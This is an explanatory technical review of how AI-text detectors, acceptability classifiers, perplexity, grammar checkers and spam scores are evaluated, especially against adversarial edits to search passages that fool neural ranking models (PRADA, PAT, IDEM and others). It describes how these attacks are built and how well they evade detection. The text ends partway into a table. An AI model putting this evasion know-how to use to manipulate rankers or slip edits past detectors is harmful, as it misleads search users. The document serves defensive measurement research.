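These measures usually compare altered text with untouched text. Researchers testing detectors of AI-written text normally alter only the machine-written documents. But people correct their grammar, reformat paragraphs and paste text between programs, so detectors also receive altered human writing. Shill and Nandi tested whether the usual comparison is fair by applying the same alterations to both human and machine-written documents.

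The experiment used 1,440 human and 720 machine-written documents from each of two public collections, RAID and DetectRL. RAID supplied eleven types of alteration, from changes in spacing and capitalization to synonyms and paraphrase, and DetectRL supplied seven. Nine detectors scored every version: five recent methods that use language models without further training, two older methods based on word probabilities, and two trained classifiers. Each detector used the same threshold throughout, set to flag 1% of unaltered human text.

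There were 162 combinations of detector and alteration. In the one-sided test, AUROC rose in 39 of them, 31 of them by a statistically significant amount, as though the alteration had made machine-written text easier to recognise. When Shill and Nandi compared altered machine text with altered human text instead, no gain was significant, and AUROC was significantly lower than on untouched text in more than half of the combinations.

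The first four examples in the table come from RAID and the fifth from DetectRL. "Log-likelihood", one of the older methods, averages the probability that a language model assigns to each word. RADAR is one of the trained classifiers.

| Detector and alteration | AUROC, nothing altered | AUROC, only machine text altered | AUROC, both altered | Altered machine text flagged | Altered human text flagged |
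|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, invisible characters | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 95% | 98% |
| Binoculars, invisible characters | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 80% | 62% |
| Binoculars, paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 68% | 14% |
| Binoculars, synonyms | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 30% | under 1% |
| RADAR, translation and back | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 43% | 37% |

The detector in the first row was reacting to the invisible characters. It flagged human documents slightly more often than machine-written ones, although its one-sided AUROC suggests it is almost perfect. On DetectRL, both older methods flagged all 1,440 human documents altered in this way. Shill and Nandi give an example of how this happens. The alteration moved human text towards the machine end of the scale by 2.3 times the original gap between the average human and machine scores, and moved machine text by 1.4 times that gap. If human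 text starts at 0 and machine text at 1, they end up at 2.3 and 2.4, almost equal and both well above where machine text started.

Fast-DetectGPT, another recent method, can run on different language models. Switching to a stronger pair of models raised its AUROC on untouched RAID text from 0.83 to 0.85, but the share of human documents it flagged after the invisible alteration rose from 2% to 99.9%. When Shill and Nandi stripped the invisible characters, every detector returned to its normal performance at the old threshold.

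Even in the one-sided test, paraphrasing raised AUROC for five of the nine detectors while lowering the detection rate at the fixed threshold for all nine. For Binoculars, AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.93 while detection fell from 74% to 68%. Synonyms made both kinds of text look more human, the opposite of what invisible characters did. The one-sided AUROC of 0.67 therefore exaggerates the damage from synonyms. The two-sided figure is 0.80, though detection still fell to 30%.

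The documents are all in English, and the collections date from 2024, so detection rates may differ for newer models. Detection also depended heavily on which model wrote the text. On unaltered text, Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.00 for ChatGPT and 0.43 for MPT, an older model, which is a bigger difference than any alteration caused. The finding about false alarms depends less on the model, because it concerns human text and the threshold was also set on human text.

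### A second baseline for manipulated passages

The test doesn't transfer directly to adversarial edits. A machine-written document is still machine-written after someone adds spaces to it, so researchers can apply the same alteration to both human-written and machine-written documents. With an edited search passage, the detector is supposed to find the alteration itself. The nearest equivalent is to test the detector on a harmless change of the same kind and size.

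The owner of the fern greenhouse might replace "small" with "little", or add "Dogs are welcome on a lead." The added sentence is a fair comparison for the inserted sentence about watering, because both are ordinary sentences but only the one about watering serves the query. If the adversarial edit is a string of words in front of the passage, the comparison could be a date or a scrap of menu text that the website's template puts there.

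Suppose a detector passes 99% of untouched passages, 75% of those with a harmless extra sentence, and 72% of those with an adversarial one. (These numbers are also invented.) The detector is mostly reacting to the presence of an extra sentence, since the pass rate is only 3 points lower when that sentence is adversarial rather than harmless. Comparing the adversarial passages only with untouched text would show a 27-point difference and make the detector look useful for catching manipulation. If the passages with harmless additions passed at 98%, the same 72% would be good evidence that the detector was responding to something specific to manipulation.

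The benchmark by Chen and colleagues pairs edited passages only with untouched originals. Without the query as input, a classifier they trained on all three editing methods reached 98.0% accuracy on new examples from the same methods. Some of that accuracy may come from traces that any inserted or replaced words would leave, and a set of harmless edits would show how much.

Someone also has to decide which changes are harmless, and researchers can disagree. At a threshold for 1% false alarms, Binoculars flagged 15.1% of the human texts that a language model had rewritten in Perrone and Romano's benchmark, and 14% of the paraphrased human texts in Shill and Nandi's study. Perrone and Romano consider the rate far too low because they count the flags as detections, while Shill and Nandi consider it far too high because they count them as false alarms. The same question arises in search, where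 a site owner who rewords a page to match common queries may be within the search engine's rules.

The harmless versions should also match the edited ones in length. At the threshold that flagged 1% of full-length human documents, RADAR flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words, and MS MARCO passages are also short.

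## Linguistic acceptability as a score

Several ranking studies try to detect their own edited passages with a classifier that estimates whether a text is acceptable English. The idea and the training data come from linguistics, where "acceptable" has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech.

### What speakers accept and what a grammar allows

A sentence is acceptable if speakers of the language judge it to be well formed. Researchers measure acceptability by asking speakers to rate sentences, for instance on a scale from 1 to 4. A sentence is grammatical under a theory if the theory's rules can produce it. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, stress that nobody can observe grammaticality directly. Linguists infer it mostly from acceptability judgements, but those also depend on how plausible a sentence is and how hard it is to follow, so a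 sentence's acceptability may not match its grammaticality.

The first example below comes from Noam Chomsky (1957), and Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) discuss it in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* The other three examples and their verdicts are invented.

| Text | Does a standard grammar allow it? | Do speakers accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorless green ideas sleep furiously. | Yes | They sense that it is well formed, although it is absurd |
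| The fern the visitor the guide greeted bought died. | Yes | Mostly not, because they lose track |
| Greenhouse closed Monday | Not as a full sentence, since "is" is missing | Yes, on a sign or in a headline |
| Ferns are made of glass. | Yes | Yes, although it is false |

The second sentence does have a meaning: the guide greeted a visitor, who bought a fern, which died. The fourth shows that acceptability is also separate from truth, since a passage full of false claims can be fully acceptable in the linguist's sense.

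Lau and colleagues also asked whether acceptability is a yes-or-no matter. They had online workers rate linguists' own examples and ordinary sentences that a machine had translated into another language and back, which introduces errors. The judgements came in degrees, both for individual raters and on average. Other linguists criticised the argument in 2018, and *Gradient Probabilistic Models vs Categorical Grammars*, a reply by Lappin and Lau, restates the claim. The dispute matters here because the classifier in the ranking studies learned from yes-or-no labels.

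### Why probability is a poor substitute

The probability a language model assigns to a sentence depends on the sentence's length and vocabulary as well as its grammar, so it doesn't directly measure acceptability. Lau and colleagues point out that "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, but the second is much less probable because "yak" is a rare word. One 16-word sentence in their experiments had an average rating of 3.69 out of 4, although it occurs only once in a collection of nearly five million sentences.

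A fixed probability cut-off cannot separate acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones either. The probabilities of all possible sentences add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a probability of 0.01 or more. Lowering the cut-off raises that limit but never removes it, but a language has infinitely many acceptable sentences.

One way to correct for length and rare words is a score called SLOR:

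SLOR = (log p(s) − log u(s)) / n

Here p(s) is the probability that the model gives the sentence, u(s) is the product of the general frequencies of its words, and n is the number of words. In an invented example, log p is −14 for the cat sentence and −20 for the yak sentence, while log u is −22 and −28. Both sentences then score 8/4 = 2, so the rarity of the word "yak" no longer lowers the second sentence's score.

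The correction is of limited help. Hu and colleagues pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five English collections and tried to separate them with five probability-based scores, including SLOR. No score had an AUROC above 0.75 with either GPT-2 or the much larger Llama-3-70B. But the same models assigned a grammatical sentence a higher probability than its own ungrammatical variant about 80% of the time.

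Their explanation is that a sentence's probability depends on what it says as well as how well formed it is. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon. Comparing two versions of the same message removes the effect of the message, so the difference in probability reflects grammar. A search company with an older copy of a page could make this comparison when a word has been swapped. The comparison would work less well for an inserted sentence, which changes the message, and a filter that has only the current page cannot make it.

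### The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability

A classifier can instead learn acceptability from labelled examples. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) introduced the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), which most such classifiers use. It contains 10,657 English sentences from 23 linguistics publications, including several syntax textbooks and a 1967 dissertation. Linguists make up such sentences to illustrate points of grammar and mark the unacceptable ones with an asterisk. CoLA uses these judgments as labels, and 70.5% of its sentences are labelled acceptable.

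"They can sing" is acceptable, while "Many evidence was provided" and "Maryann should leaving" are not. The unacceptable sentences tend to closely resemble acceptable ones and contain one identifiable error, because they were written to isolate a single rule.

Warstadt and colleagues left out sentences that are odd only because of how the world works, such as "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour", and those that only break a rule taught in school, such as the one against ending a sentence with a preposition. They also left out sentences with impossible words like "arrivable" and sentences that are bad only under one particular reading. They replaced words outside the 100,000 most frequent in a large collection of British texts, changing "unscrews" to "detaches", for example. They also completed fragments, so "The Bill's book" became "The Bill's book has a red cover", which is still unacceptable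 but has a verb.

Less than 3% of the examples had an intermediate mark in the original publication. Warstadt and colleagues discarded the mildly doubtful ones and labelled the more doubtful ones unacceptable, so the corpus has no label for slightly awkward sentences.

Five doctoral students in linguistics judged 200 of the sentences to test how reproducible the labels are. On average, the students agreed with the published label 86.1% of the time. Scanning errors, which affect an estimated 1–2% of the sentences, cause some of the disagreement. Warstadt and colleagues attribute the rest to missing context or to differences in dialect between the students and the original authors.

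An agreement of 86.1% sounds high, but someone who called every sentence acceptable would already be right 70.5% of the time. The usual score for CoLA is therefore the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely two sets of yes-or-no verdicts go together:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences that a classifier labels correctly. FP is the number of unacceptable sentences it accepts, and FN is the number of acceptable sentences it rejects. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. A classifier whose verdicts are unrelated to the labels scores 0 on average, even when one label is much more common than the other.

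Suppose a classifier is tested on 70 acceptable and 30 unacceptable sentences. It accepts 65 of the acceptable ones and rejects 15 of the unacceptable ones, so its accuracy is 80%. Its MCC is (65 × 15 − 15 × 5) / √(80 × 70 × 30 × 20) = 900/1,833, or about 0.49. The MCC better reflects the fact that the classifier accepted half of the unacceptable sentences.

The students' average MCC was 0.697. Warstadt and colleagues' best network in 2018 scored 0.341 on new sentences from publications in its training data and 0.281 on sentences from other publications. All of their networks trained on CoLA's labels did worse on the unfamiliar publications, one by about half, even though those were also works of linguistics. Later models are much stronger, but the drop is a reason to be cautious about applying a CoLA classifier to text not written by linguists.

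### From a label to a number

Today these classifiers are usually based on RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook researchers released in 2019 after training it on a large amount of text, much of it from the web. Researchers then fine-tune it on CoLA, which means they train it further for the specific task of judging acceptability.

The fine-tuned model splits a text into tokens and processes them together. It then produces two numbers, a for "acceptable" and u for "unacceptable". A standard formula called softmax turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

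score = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵘ)

The score depends only on the difference between the two numbers. It is 0.5 if they are equal, 0.73 if a is larger by 1, and 0.95 if a is larger by 3.

A score of 0.73 is the model's estimate of the probability that the right label is "acceptable", not a measure of how well formed the text is. A slightly clumsy sentence and a hopeless one would have had the same label in training, so the model wasn't taught to score them differently. Scores may still correlate with human ratings to some extent, but researchers have to test that.

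Chen and colleagues used a public RoBERTa classifier of this kind as one of the detectors in their benchmark. They gave each MS MARCO passage a single score and discarded passages below a threshold. They tuned this threshold for accuracy, as they had the perplexity threshold. The best value ranged from 0.62 to 0.78, depending on which edits they used for tuning.

Even at the lowest of these thresholds, the detector flagged 21.6% of the original passages, and at 0.78 it flagged 39.6%. About 18% of the originals therefore scored between the two thresholds, where the model rates text as acceptable but with little confidence. Whether the detector flags those passages depends on which edits the researchers happened to have when they tuned the threshold.

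### From textbook sentences to web pages

CoLA's items are single sentences that someone wrote for a grammatical argument. An MS MARCO passage usually has several sentences, and an extraction program may have cut it off halfway through one. The website of the fern greenhouse might contain this (the text is invented):

*Open 9–5, closed Mondays. Ferns, pots, gift cards. Visitors can walk past forty kinds of fern and buy a small pot to*

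Nobody would suspect manipulation here. The first two items are normal on a website, and the third is just cut off. But CoLA contains few examples like these, because Warstadt and colleagues turned fragments into full sentences. A classifier trained on CoLA might therefore give this passage a low score, and even give a higher score to an edited version that adds a complete sentence about watering.

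It is also unclear how one bad sentence among several good ones affects the classifier's score, because the fine-tuning data contained no such cases. Researchers could score each sentence separately, but they would then have to choose how to combine the scores. If three sentences score 0.95 and the fourth scores 0.10, the passage passes a threshold of 0.67 when the scores are averaged (0.74) but fails when the lowest score is used.

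The best evidence on unfamiliar kinds of text comes from research on style transfer, which rewrites a sentence in another style while keeping its meaning. In *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) fine-tuned a large version of RoBERTa on CoLA to check the fluency of rewritten sentences. They also ran it on the human-written originals in eleven styles, eight of which appear in the table.

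| Human-written text | Share the classifier accepted |
|---|---|
| American English prose, 1990–2010 | 96.8% |
| American English prose, 1810–1830 | 89.1% |
| The Bible | 87.5% |
| English tweets | 79.9% |
| Transcripts of phone conversations | 63.1% |
| Tweets in African American English | 56.4% |
| James Joyce | 48.2% |
| Romantic poetry | 40.2% |

The classifier's false-alarm rate is 3.2% on modern edited prose, about 20% on tweets and almost 60% on Romantic poetry. Krishna and colleagues warn that fluency scores on this collection could mislead, and they attribute the problem to unusual vocabulary and syntax, which CoLA does not cover. Web passages range from edited prose to forum posts, so their false-alarm rate probably falls somewhere in between. Chen and colleagues' 26% at a threshold of 0.67 is consistent with this, though they used a different version of the classifier and probably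 a stricter threshold.

In the two rows of tweets, the classifier flagged 43.6% of those in African American English and 20.1% of the general sample. Acceptability always depends on the community of speakers, because a sentence that follows the rules of one dialect may break those of another. CoLA reflects the judgements of the linguists who wrote its sources. Other languages and varieties now have separate collections, such as *QFrCoLA* (2025) for Quebec French. A search company that filtered pages with a CoLA classifier would risk removing many harmless pages because of their authors' dialect.

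### How well the score matches human readers

Krishna and colleagues chose a CoLA classifier because they distrusted perplexity, which has no upper limit and can be low for unnatural sentences made of common words. Of the 23 earlier papers they surveyed, only ten had measured fluency automatically, and nine of those used perplexity. They justified the classifier by reporting that it accepted 89.7% of the human-written reference sentences in a collection of formal and informal English, and 79.1% in one of Shakespeare and modern paraphrases. These figures show that the classifier accepts most good sentences, but not whether it rejects bad ones, since a classifier that accepted everything would score 100%.

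*AuthorMix* (Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared CoLA scores with human judgements in a more demanding test. Five systems each rewrote the same 50 sentences from literary works in another author's style, and three native speakers judged whether each of the 250 rewrites was grammatical. The Spearman correlation between these judgements and the CoLA scores was 0.41, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. The classifier therefore detected part of what the readers noticed but also missed a good deal.

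The readers also disagreed with one another. Pairs of readers gave the same answer about 70% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.19. Thillainathan and colleagues say alpha was low because most of the rewrites were grammatical, which makes agreement by chance more likely.

Noisy ratings limit how well any measure can correlate with them. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.19, the average of three has a reliability of about (3 × 0.19) / (1 + 2 × 0.19) = 0.41. By the usual rule of thumb, the expected correlation for even a perfect measure is then at most √0.41, or about 0.64. The classifier's correlation of 0.41, which equals the reliability only by coincidence, looks respectable against that limit, though the calculation is rough.

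In their results, a system called TinyStyler had a CoLA score of 0.68 across its 1,600 rewrites, but readers gave it a fluency score of 0.49. The readers had seen only 50 of the rewrites, and the CoLA score on those 50 was 0.54, so most of the apparent disagreement came from comparing different sentences. The same thing could easily happen in a ranking study that runs its classifier on thousands of passages and shows a few dozen to people.

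These were single sentences of literary English, so the correlation may be lower for web passages with fragments and lists. To find out, researchers would have to collect human ratings of both edited and unedited passages.

Another way to score acceptability is to ask a newer language model directly. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) found that GPT-4's fluency ratings correlated fairly well with human ratings of sentences rewritten to change their sentiment. Explicit questions about grammar are less reliable. According to *Explain-then-Process* (2025), models often begin by paraphrasing or translating the sentences they are supposed to compare, which obscures the feature that makes one of them unacceptable. Hu and colleagues add that a model that had never encountered the word "grammatical" could have learned the rules of English and still fail to answer the question. Current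 models are far better than GPT-4, but a wrong answer from any model may still mean that it misinterpreted the task.

### Mean score and share above a threshold

A paper can summarize a classifier's scores for a set of passages as the mean score or as the share of passages above a threshold. Krishna and colleagues report the share, as does *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer* (2023), which defines fluency as the percentage of sentences that a CoLA classifier accepts. Both measures range from 0 to 1, or 0% to 100%, and papers may call either one "acceptability", but they can rank two sets of passages in opposite orders.

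Here are two invented sets of ten scores.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.66, 0.65, 0.63, 0.62, 0.61, 0.60, 0.58, 0.56, 0.55, 0.24 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96, 0.45, 0.42, 0.40, 0.38 |
| Mean score | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Share above 0.5 | 90% | 60% |
| Share above 0.67 | 0% | 60% |

Set A has the lower mean but the higher pass rate at a threshold of 0.5. Nine of its passages score just above the threshold, and a pass rate ignores the margin. Set B has six excellent scores, which raise its mean, and four just below the threshold. If the threshold rises to 0.67, the value used in one of Chen and colleagues' tests, every passage in set A fails, while set B's pass rate stays the same.

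For a search company, the share of passages above the threshold it uses is more informative than the mean, because a filter either keeps a passage or discards it. The mean is better for detecting a small shift that affects many passages without moving them across the threshold. In a small sample, however, the share can change only in large steps. In the mixed sample of 32 passages that Bigdeli and colleagues used for EMPRA, a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 in one passage's score would lower the share above 0.5 by about three percentage points and barely change the mean.

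If a paper published the score of every original and edited passage, readers could calculate both numbers at any threshold and see how many passages score close to it.

### A pass means well-formed text

When a paper reports that an edited passage passed detection by this classifier, it has shown that a model trained on linguists' examples rated the text as well formed. The classifier was not fine-tuned on any manipulated passages, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and CoLA's labels don't cover manipulation. It can detect an edit only through a side effect, such as broken grammar. It also doesn't receive the query, so it cannot take into account that a well-formed inserted sentence matches it.

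A classifier trained on one editing method may come to depend on traces that only this method leaves. The acceptability classifier is not trained on manipulated text, and Chen and colleagues found that it generally performed better on unfamiliar methods. A low acceptability score can therefore be a useful first warning, despite the false alarms.

A high score is weaker evidence about stealth. Bigdeli and colleagues present the fluency of EMPRA's passages as a sign that neither people nor machines will notice the edits. That inference is reasonable for a machine that checks grammar, but it does not extend to detectors that measure something else.

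## Perplexity, grammar checkers and spam scores

Studies of edited search passages usually report three automatic measures besides acceptability: perplexity, a grammar check and a spam score. Only the spam score comes from research on manipulated web pages. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is and the grammar check measures how correct it is, and researchers hope that edited passages will do worse on both.

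### How perplexity works

A language model reads a text from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens and tᵢ is the i-th token. Suppose a model splits "Ferns like damp soil" into four tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50. The natural logarithms are −4.61, −3.00, −2.30 and −0.69, which add up to −10.60. The average negative log-probability is 2.65, so the perplexity is exp(2.65), or about 14.1. This is the same average uncertainty as in a choice among about 14 equally likely tokens.

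Replacing "soil" with a word that has a probability of 0.0005 raises the perplexity to 79.5, because making one token a thousand times less likely multiplies the perplexity by 1000^(1/4), or 5.6. In a passage of 100 tokens, the same change would multiply it by 1000^(1/100), or 1.07. A single strange word can therefore dominate the score of a short text but barely affect that of a long one. Short texts also tend to have higher perplexity because the model has little context for the first few tokens.

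Perplexity also depends on the scoring model, which in these studies is usually GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019. A better model generally gives ordinary text a lower perplexity. Two models that give the whole sentence the same probability can still produce different perplexities if they split it into different numbers of tokens. If one of them breaks "Ferns" into two tokens, the total of −10.60 is divided by five instead of four, and the perplexity is 8.3 instead of 14.1. A perplexity is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the model. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SentAttack*, report perplexities of 61.3 for their own edits and 58.1 for a rival's, and say only that they used a language model.

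Figures from different papers agree fairly well when the papers use the same model on the same kind of text. *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023), which introduced IDEM, and *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli and colleagues) report the same average for original texts at ranks 51 to 100. Their averages for the bottom of the list differ by less than one point.

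A text's subject also affects its perplexity. "Nephrolepis exaltata tolerates dry air" is as well written as "Ferns like damp soil", but it would probably have a much higher perplexity because the Latin name is rare. A filter with one threshold for every page would tend to flag pages on botany, medicine and law more often than household tips.

### Why low perplexity can mislead

Repetition can lower perplexity because repeated text is easy to predict. Suppose the text is "Ferns like damp soil" twice in a row, and the model gives the four tokens of the second copy probabilities of 0.20, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The perplexity of the whole text is then 4.8, about a third of the value for the single sentence. The repeated text therefore scores as more fluent, even though a reader would find the repetition odd.

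Stock phrases have a similar effect. The IDEM paper shows several edited versions of a passage about carrying a baby, which originally has a perplexity of 33.9. Adding the sentence "Wearing your baby on back is always a good idea" lowers the perplexity to 29.4. Adding "A child of any age can wear shoes with a sling", which makes no sense, gives 33.7. Putting that same sentence in a different position gives 39.1, so sentence order affected perplexity more than the absurdity of the added sentence did.

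Because perplexity is averaged over all tokens, adding a predictable sentence can also improve the score of the whole passage. If a passage has 88 tokens with a perplexity of 40, and an edit adds 12 tokens with a perplexity of 20, the new passage has a perplexity of 36.8. This helps explain how edited passages can score better than their originals. *Attack-in-the-Chain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind AttChain, reports an average perplexity of 38.3 for the edited documents and 43.8 for the originals.

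In the papers, such a result counts as good fluency. Researchers who build detectors of AI-written text would see unusually predictable text as a sign that a machine wrote it. Both readings can be right. A language model wrote the new text in AttChain's edits, and Liu and colleagues themselves suggest detectors of machine-written text as a possible defence.

Averaging over passages can also hide outliers. If 98 of 100 edited passages have a perplexity of 35 and two have a perplexity of 150, the mean is 37.3, the same as for the originals in the IDEM paper, but the two extreme passages would stand out. Real collections do have long tails, and in the defence benchmark by Chen and colleagues, about 1.2% of the edited passages had a perplexity above 472. A few such values can raise the mean considerably, so a high mean doesn't show that most of the edits are clumsy. A median and a few percentiles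 would be more informative, as would a plot like the one in the AttChain paper, which shows that the distributions for edited and original documents largely overlap.

### What a grammar checker counts

A grammar checker marks individual faults and suggests corrections. In 2023, Chen and colleagues ran Grammarly, a commercial writing assistant, on 100 passages edited by each method and recorded three measures. "Correctness" is the average number of spelling, grammar and punctuation mistakes per passage. "Suggestions" is the average number of comments on matters such as wordy or unclear sentences. The quality score is Grammarly's mark out of 100 for the whole set of passages. The table also includes the average perplexity from the same paper, measured on 5,000 passages originally ranked 51 to 100.

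| Passages | Correctness issues | Suggestions | Quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 1.80 | 4.23 | 59 | 37.3 |
| Query+ | 2.39 | 6.50 | 49 | 45.4 |
| PRADA | 5.51 | 11.0 | 22 | 94.4 |
| Brittle-BERT | 3.74 | 7.12 | 41 | 107.9 |
| PAT | 2.40 | 6.21 | 52 | 50.9 |
| IDEM | 2.31 | 5.18 | 57 | 36.4 |

The original passages score only 59 and average almost two mistakes each, so the increase over the originals is the useful figure. IDEM adds about half a mistake per passage, while PRADA adds 3.7. PRADA's substitutions are scattered through the text, and each one can break the grammar around it. In the passage about the baby, "help you bond" became "help you bondage".

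Brittle-BERT adds only 1.9 mistakes, although its prefixes are nonsense. One includes the words "chestnut beyonce rappers commercially". Most of those words are spelled correctly, so a checker that looks for specific faults may find little to mark. The number of rules a text breaks can be a poor guide to how strange it looks.

IDEM's count of correctness issues is also very close to PAT's and even Query+'s. With 100 passages, a difference of 0.1 mistakes per passage could easily be chance, and the paper reports no spread. IDEM's advantage over these two methods therefore depends on the suggestions and the quality score. Grammarly doesn't publish a formula that would let researchers recalculate that score.

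Longer texts also tend to contain more mistakes. If a typical passage has 73 words and IDEM adds twelve, the rate rises from about 2.5 to 2.7 mistakes per 100 words. Most of the extra half mistake may therefore come from the added length, and a harmless extra sentence might have added nearly as many mistakes.

### The same number with opposite meanings

Grammar scores from different papers often can't be compared, even when they look alike. *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2024) introduced RL-MARA, which combines edits to words, phrases and whole sentences. Both this paper and the IDEM paper use Grammarly and report 59 for the original texts. In the IDEM paper that number is a quality score, so higher is better, but in the RL-MARA paper it is the average number of errors, so lower is better. PRADA does badly in both,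 with a quality score of 22 in the IDEM paper and an average of 108 errors in the RL-MARA paper.

The original texts have 1.80 errors in the IDEM paper and 59 in the RL-MARA paper, partly because the RL-MARA experiments use whole web documents, which are much longer than passages. The published figures don't show how much of the gap comes from length and how much from a different way of counting.

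The grammar checkers have also changed. Wei and colleagues add up the errors found by Grammarly and by a checker from the education company Chegg, so a mistake that both tools find presumably counts twice. They report 127 errors for their own method and 138 for a rival, based on 32 examples each. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli and colleagues use LanguageTool, which has its own rules. A lower error count than in the IDEM paper could therefore mean cleaner edits or a checker that flags fewer mistakes.

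Checking the originals with the same tool in the same study removes some of these problems, because a lenient tool is lenient with both versions. But the increases in errors still can't be compared directly across tools. A tool with many punctuation rules may find extra errors in an inserted sentence, while one with many spelling rules may find them mainly in substituted words.

### How a spam score works

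The spam score in these studies usually comes from OSD, short for Online Spam Detection, a method from 2008 and 2009. It gives a text a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be term spam, meaning text stuffed with words that help it rank. According to Chen and colleagues, who used it as a detector, OSD relies mainly on TF-IDF. This is a classic way of weighting words:

TF-IDF = (times the word occurs in the text) × log(texts in the collection / texts that contain the word)

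Suppose "ferns" occurs in 8,800 of the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages. Its second factor is then log(1,000), or 6.9. A common word that occurs in half of all passages has a factor of log(2), or 0.7. If a passage repeats each of them five times, "ferns" contributes 34.5 and the common word only 3.5. (Versions of the formula differ in detail, and OSD turns these weights into its own score.)

Words like "ferns" also matter most in a query, so a spam score built on these weights rises when an edit adds query words. For example, the invented sentence "Staff water the ferns every few days" adds both "water" and "ferns". Liu and colleagues found that OSD flagged IDEM's edits more often than PRADA's or PAT's, and they attribute this to the query words in the inserted sentences.

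Relevant pages also contain query words, so a score like OSD can't easily distinguish them from pages merely made to look relevant. A page about watering ferns, for example, can hardly avoid the words "water" and "ferns". When Chen and colleagues used OSD as a filter at one threshold, it discarded an average of 0.74 relevant passages per query, although a query typically has only one. The perplexity filter discarded 0.31.

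TF-IDF ignores word order, so grammar doesn't affect the weights. "Ferns like damp soil" and "soil damp like ferns" have identical TF-IDF weights, though the second would have much higher perplexity. Repeating the sentence about damp soil lowers its perplexity but doubles the weight of every word. A clumsy synonym can even lower the spam score if it replaces a word the passage used often.

Spam scores, like grammar scores, are hard to compare across studies. The RL-MARA and AttChain papers test thresholds between 0.02 and 0.08 on whole documents. On MS MARCO passages, Chen and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.14 flagged 38.6% of the originals, so 0.08 would flag at least as many. One likely reason for the high rate is that each occurrence of a word makes up a larger share of a short text. The RL-MARA and AttChain papers don't report the share of originals above each threshold, so readers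 can use their figures to rank the editing methods but not to tell how far an edit raised the score.

### Grading edits on the criterion that selected them

Many editing methods generate a large number of candidates and keep the one that scores best on some combination of relevance and fluency. If fluency is also an evaluation metric, part of the good score comes from this selection.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose a method has 100 equally fluent candidate sentences, and a scoring program rates each one with a normally distributed random error. The highest rating will, on average, exceed that candidate's true value by about 2.5 standard deviations, purely by luck. A second program with exactly the same errors would overrate the candidate by the same amount. If the second program's errors had the same spread but a correlation of 0.6 with the first's, it would still overrate the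 candidate by about 1.5 standard deviations. A second program therefore helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first's, and two language models trained on similar web text may share many errors.

IDEM is a partial example. It selects sentences using a relevance score and a coherence score from BERT, a language model that estimates whether one piece of text follows naturally from another. The evaluation uses GPT-2's perplexity, a different but related measure. When Chen and colleagues selected on coherence alone, average perplexity fell from the originals' 37.3 to 31.8 for passages at ranks 51 to 100, and from 50.5 to 43.6 for those at the bottom. This probably does not mean that the edits made the passages more natural than ordinary web text.

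This doesn't explain the low perplexity in IDEM's main results, though. Perplexity hardly changed until coherence had nearly all the weight, and the main experiments gave coherence half or less. The low values probably have more to do with a language model having written the sentences. That is a milder form of the same problem, because language models learn to produce likely text, and likely text has low perplexity.

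PAT and Brittle-BERT both add a short prefix, but only PAT includes a fluency criterion, so it is expected to have lower perplexity, and its perplexity is less than half of Brittle-BERT's. PAT also has fewer Grammarly correctness issues, 2.40 against 3.74. This is better evidence of a real improvement because PAT did not use Grammarly to choose its tokens, although the two methods differ in other ways.

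The cleanest test is in the RL-MARA paper, where Liu and colleagues ran their method with and without a reward for naturalness. The reward came from ChatGPT's ratings of each edited document for fluency and similarity to the original. With the reward, perplexity fell from 89.5 to 53.5 and the error count from 103 to 65. Human ratings of fluency also rose, from 2.97 to 3.90 out of 5, so the gain was not just agreement between two language models' scores.

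In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli and colleagues keep a candidate sentence only if it passes a "coherence" test. The test counts key terms from the query and the top-ranked passages, or close equivalents, and discards sentences with too few. Despite its name, it is closer to a spam score than to a measure of fluency such as perplexity, except that a higher count is better.

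## Which edits each detector catches

In their 2023 benchmark, Chen and colleagues scored edited passages with the acceptability classifier, perplexity and the OSD spam score, and also trained classifiers to recognise the edits. The editing methods and language models are old, so the percentages describe that period, but the comparison is still useful because every detector scored the same texts.

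For each query, they picked one passage for each of three editing methods, PRADA, PAT and IDEM. They dropped the edits that hadn't raised a passage's rank, which left 143,897 pairs for training and 10,065 pairs, from other queries, for testing. Few edits failed, since the test set has a PRADA pair for 93% of its queries and an IDEM pair for more than 99%. Dropping the failures therefore matters less here than it would for a weaker editing method.

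The table shows the share of test-set passages that each filter flagged. The thresholds gave the best accuracy on training pairs from all three methods.

| Filter | PRADA (word substitution) | PAT (token prefix) | IDEM (inserted sentence) | Originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
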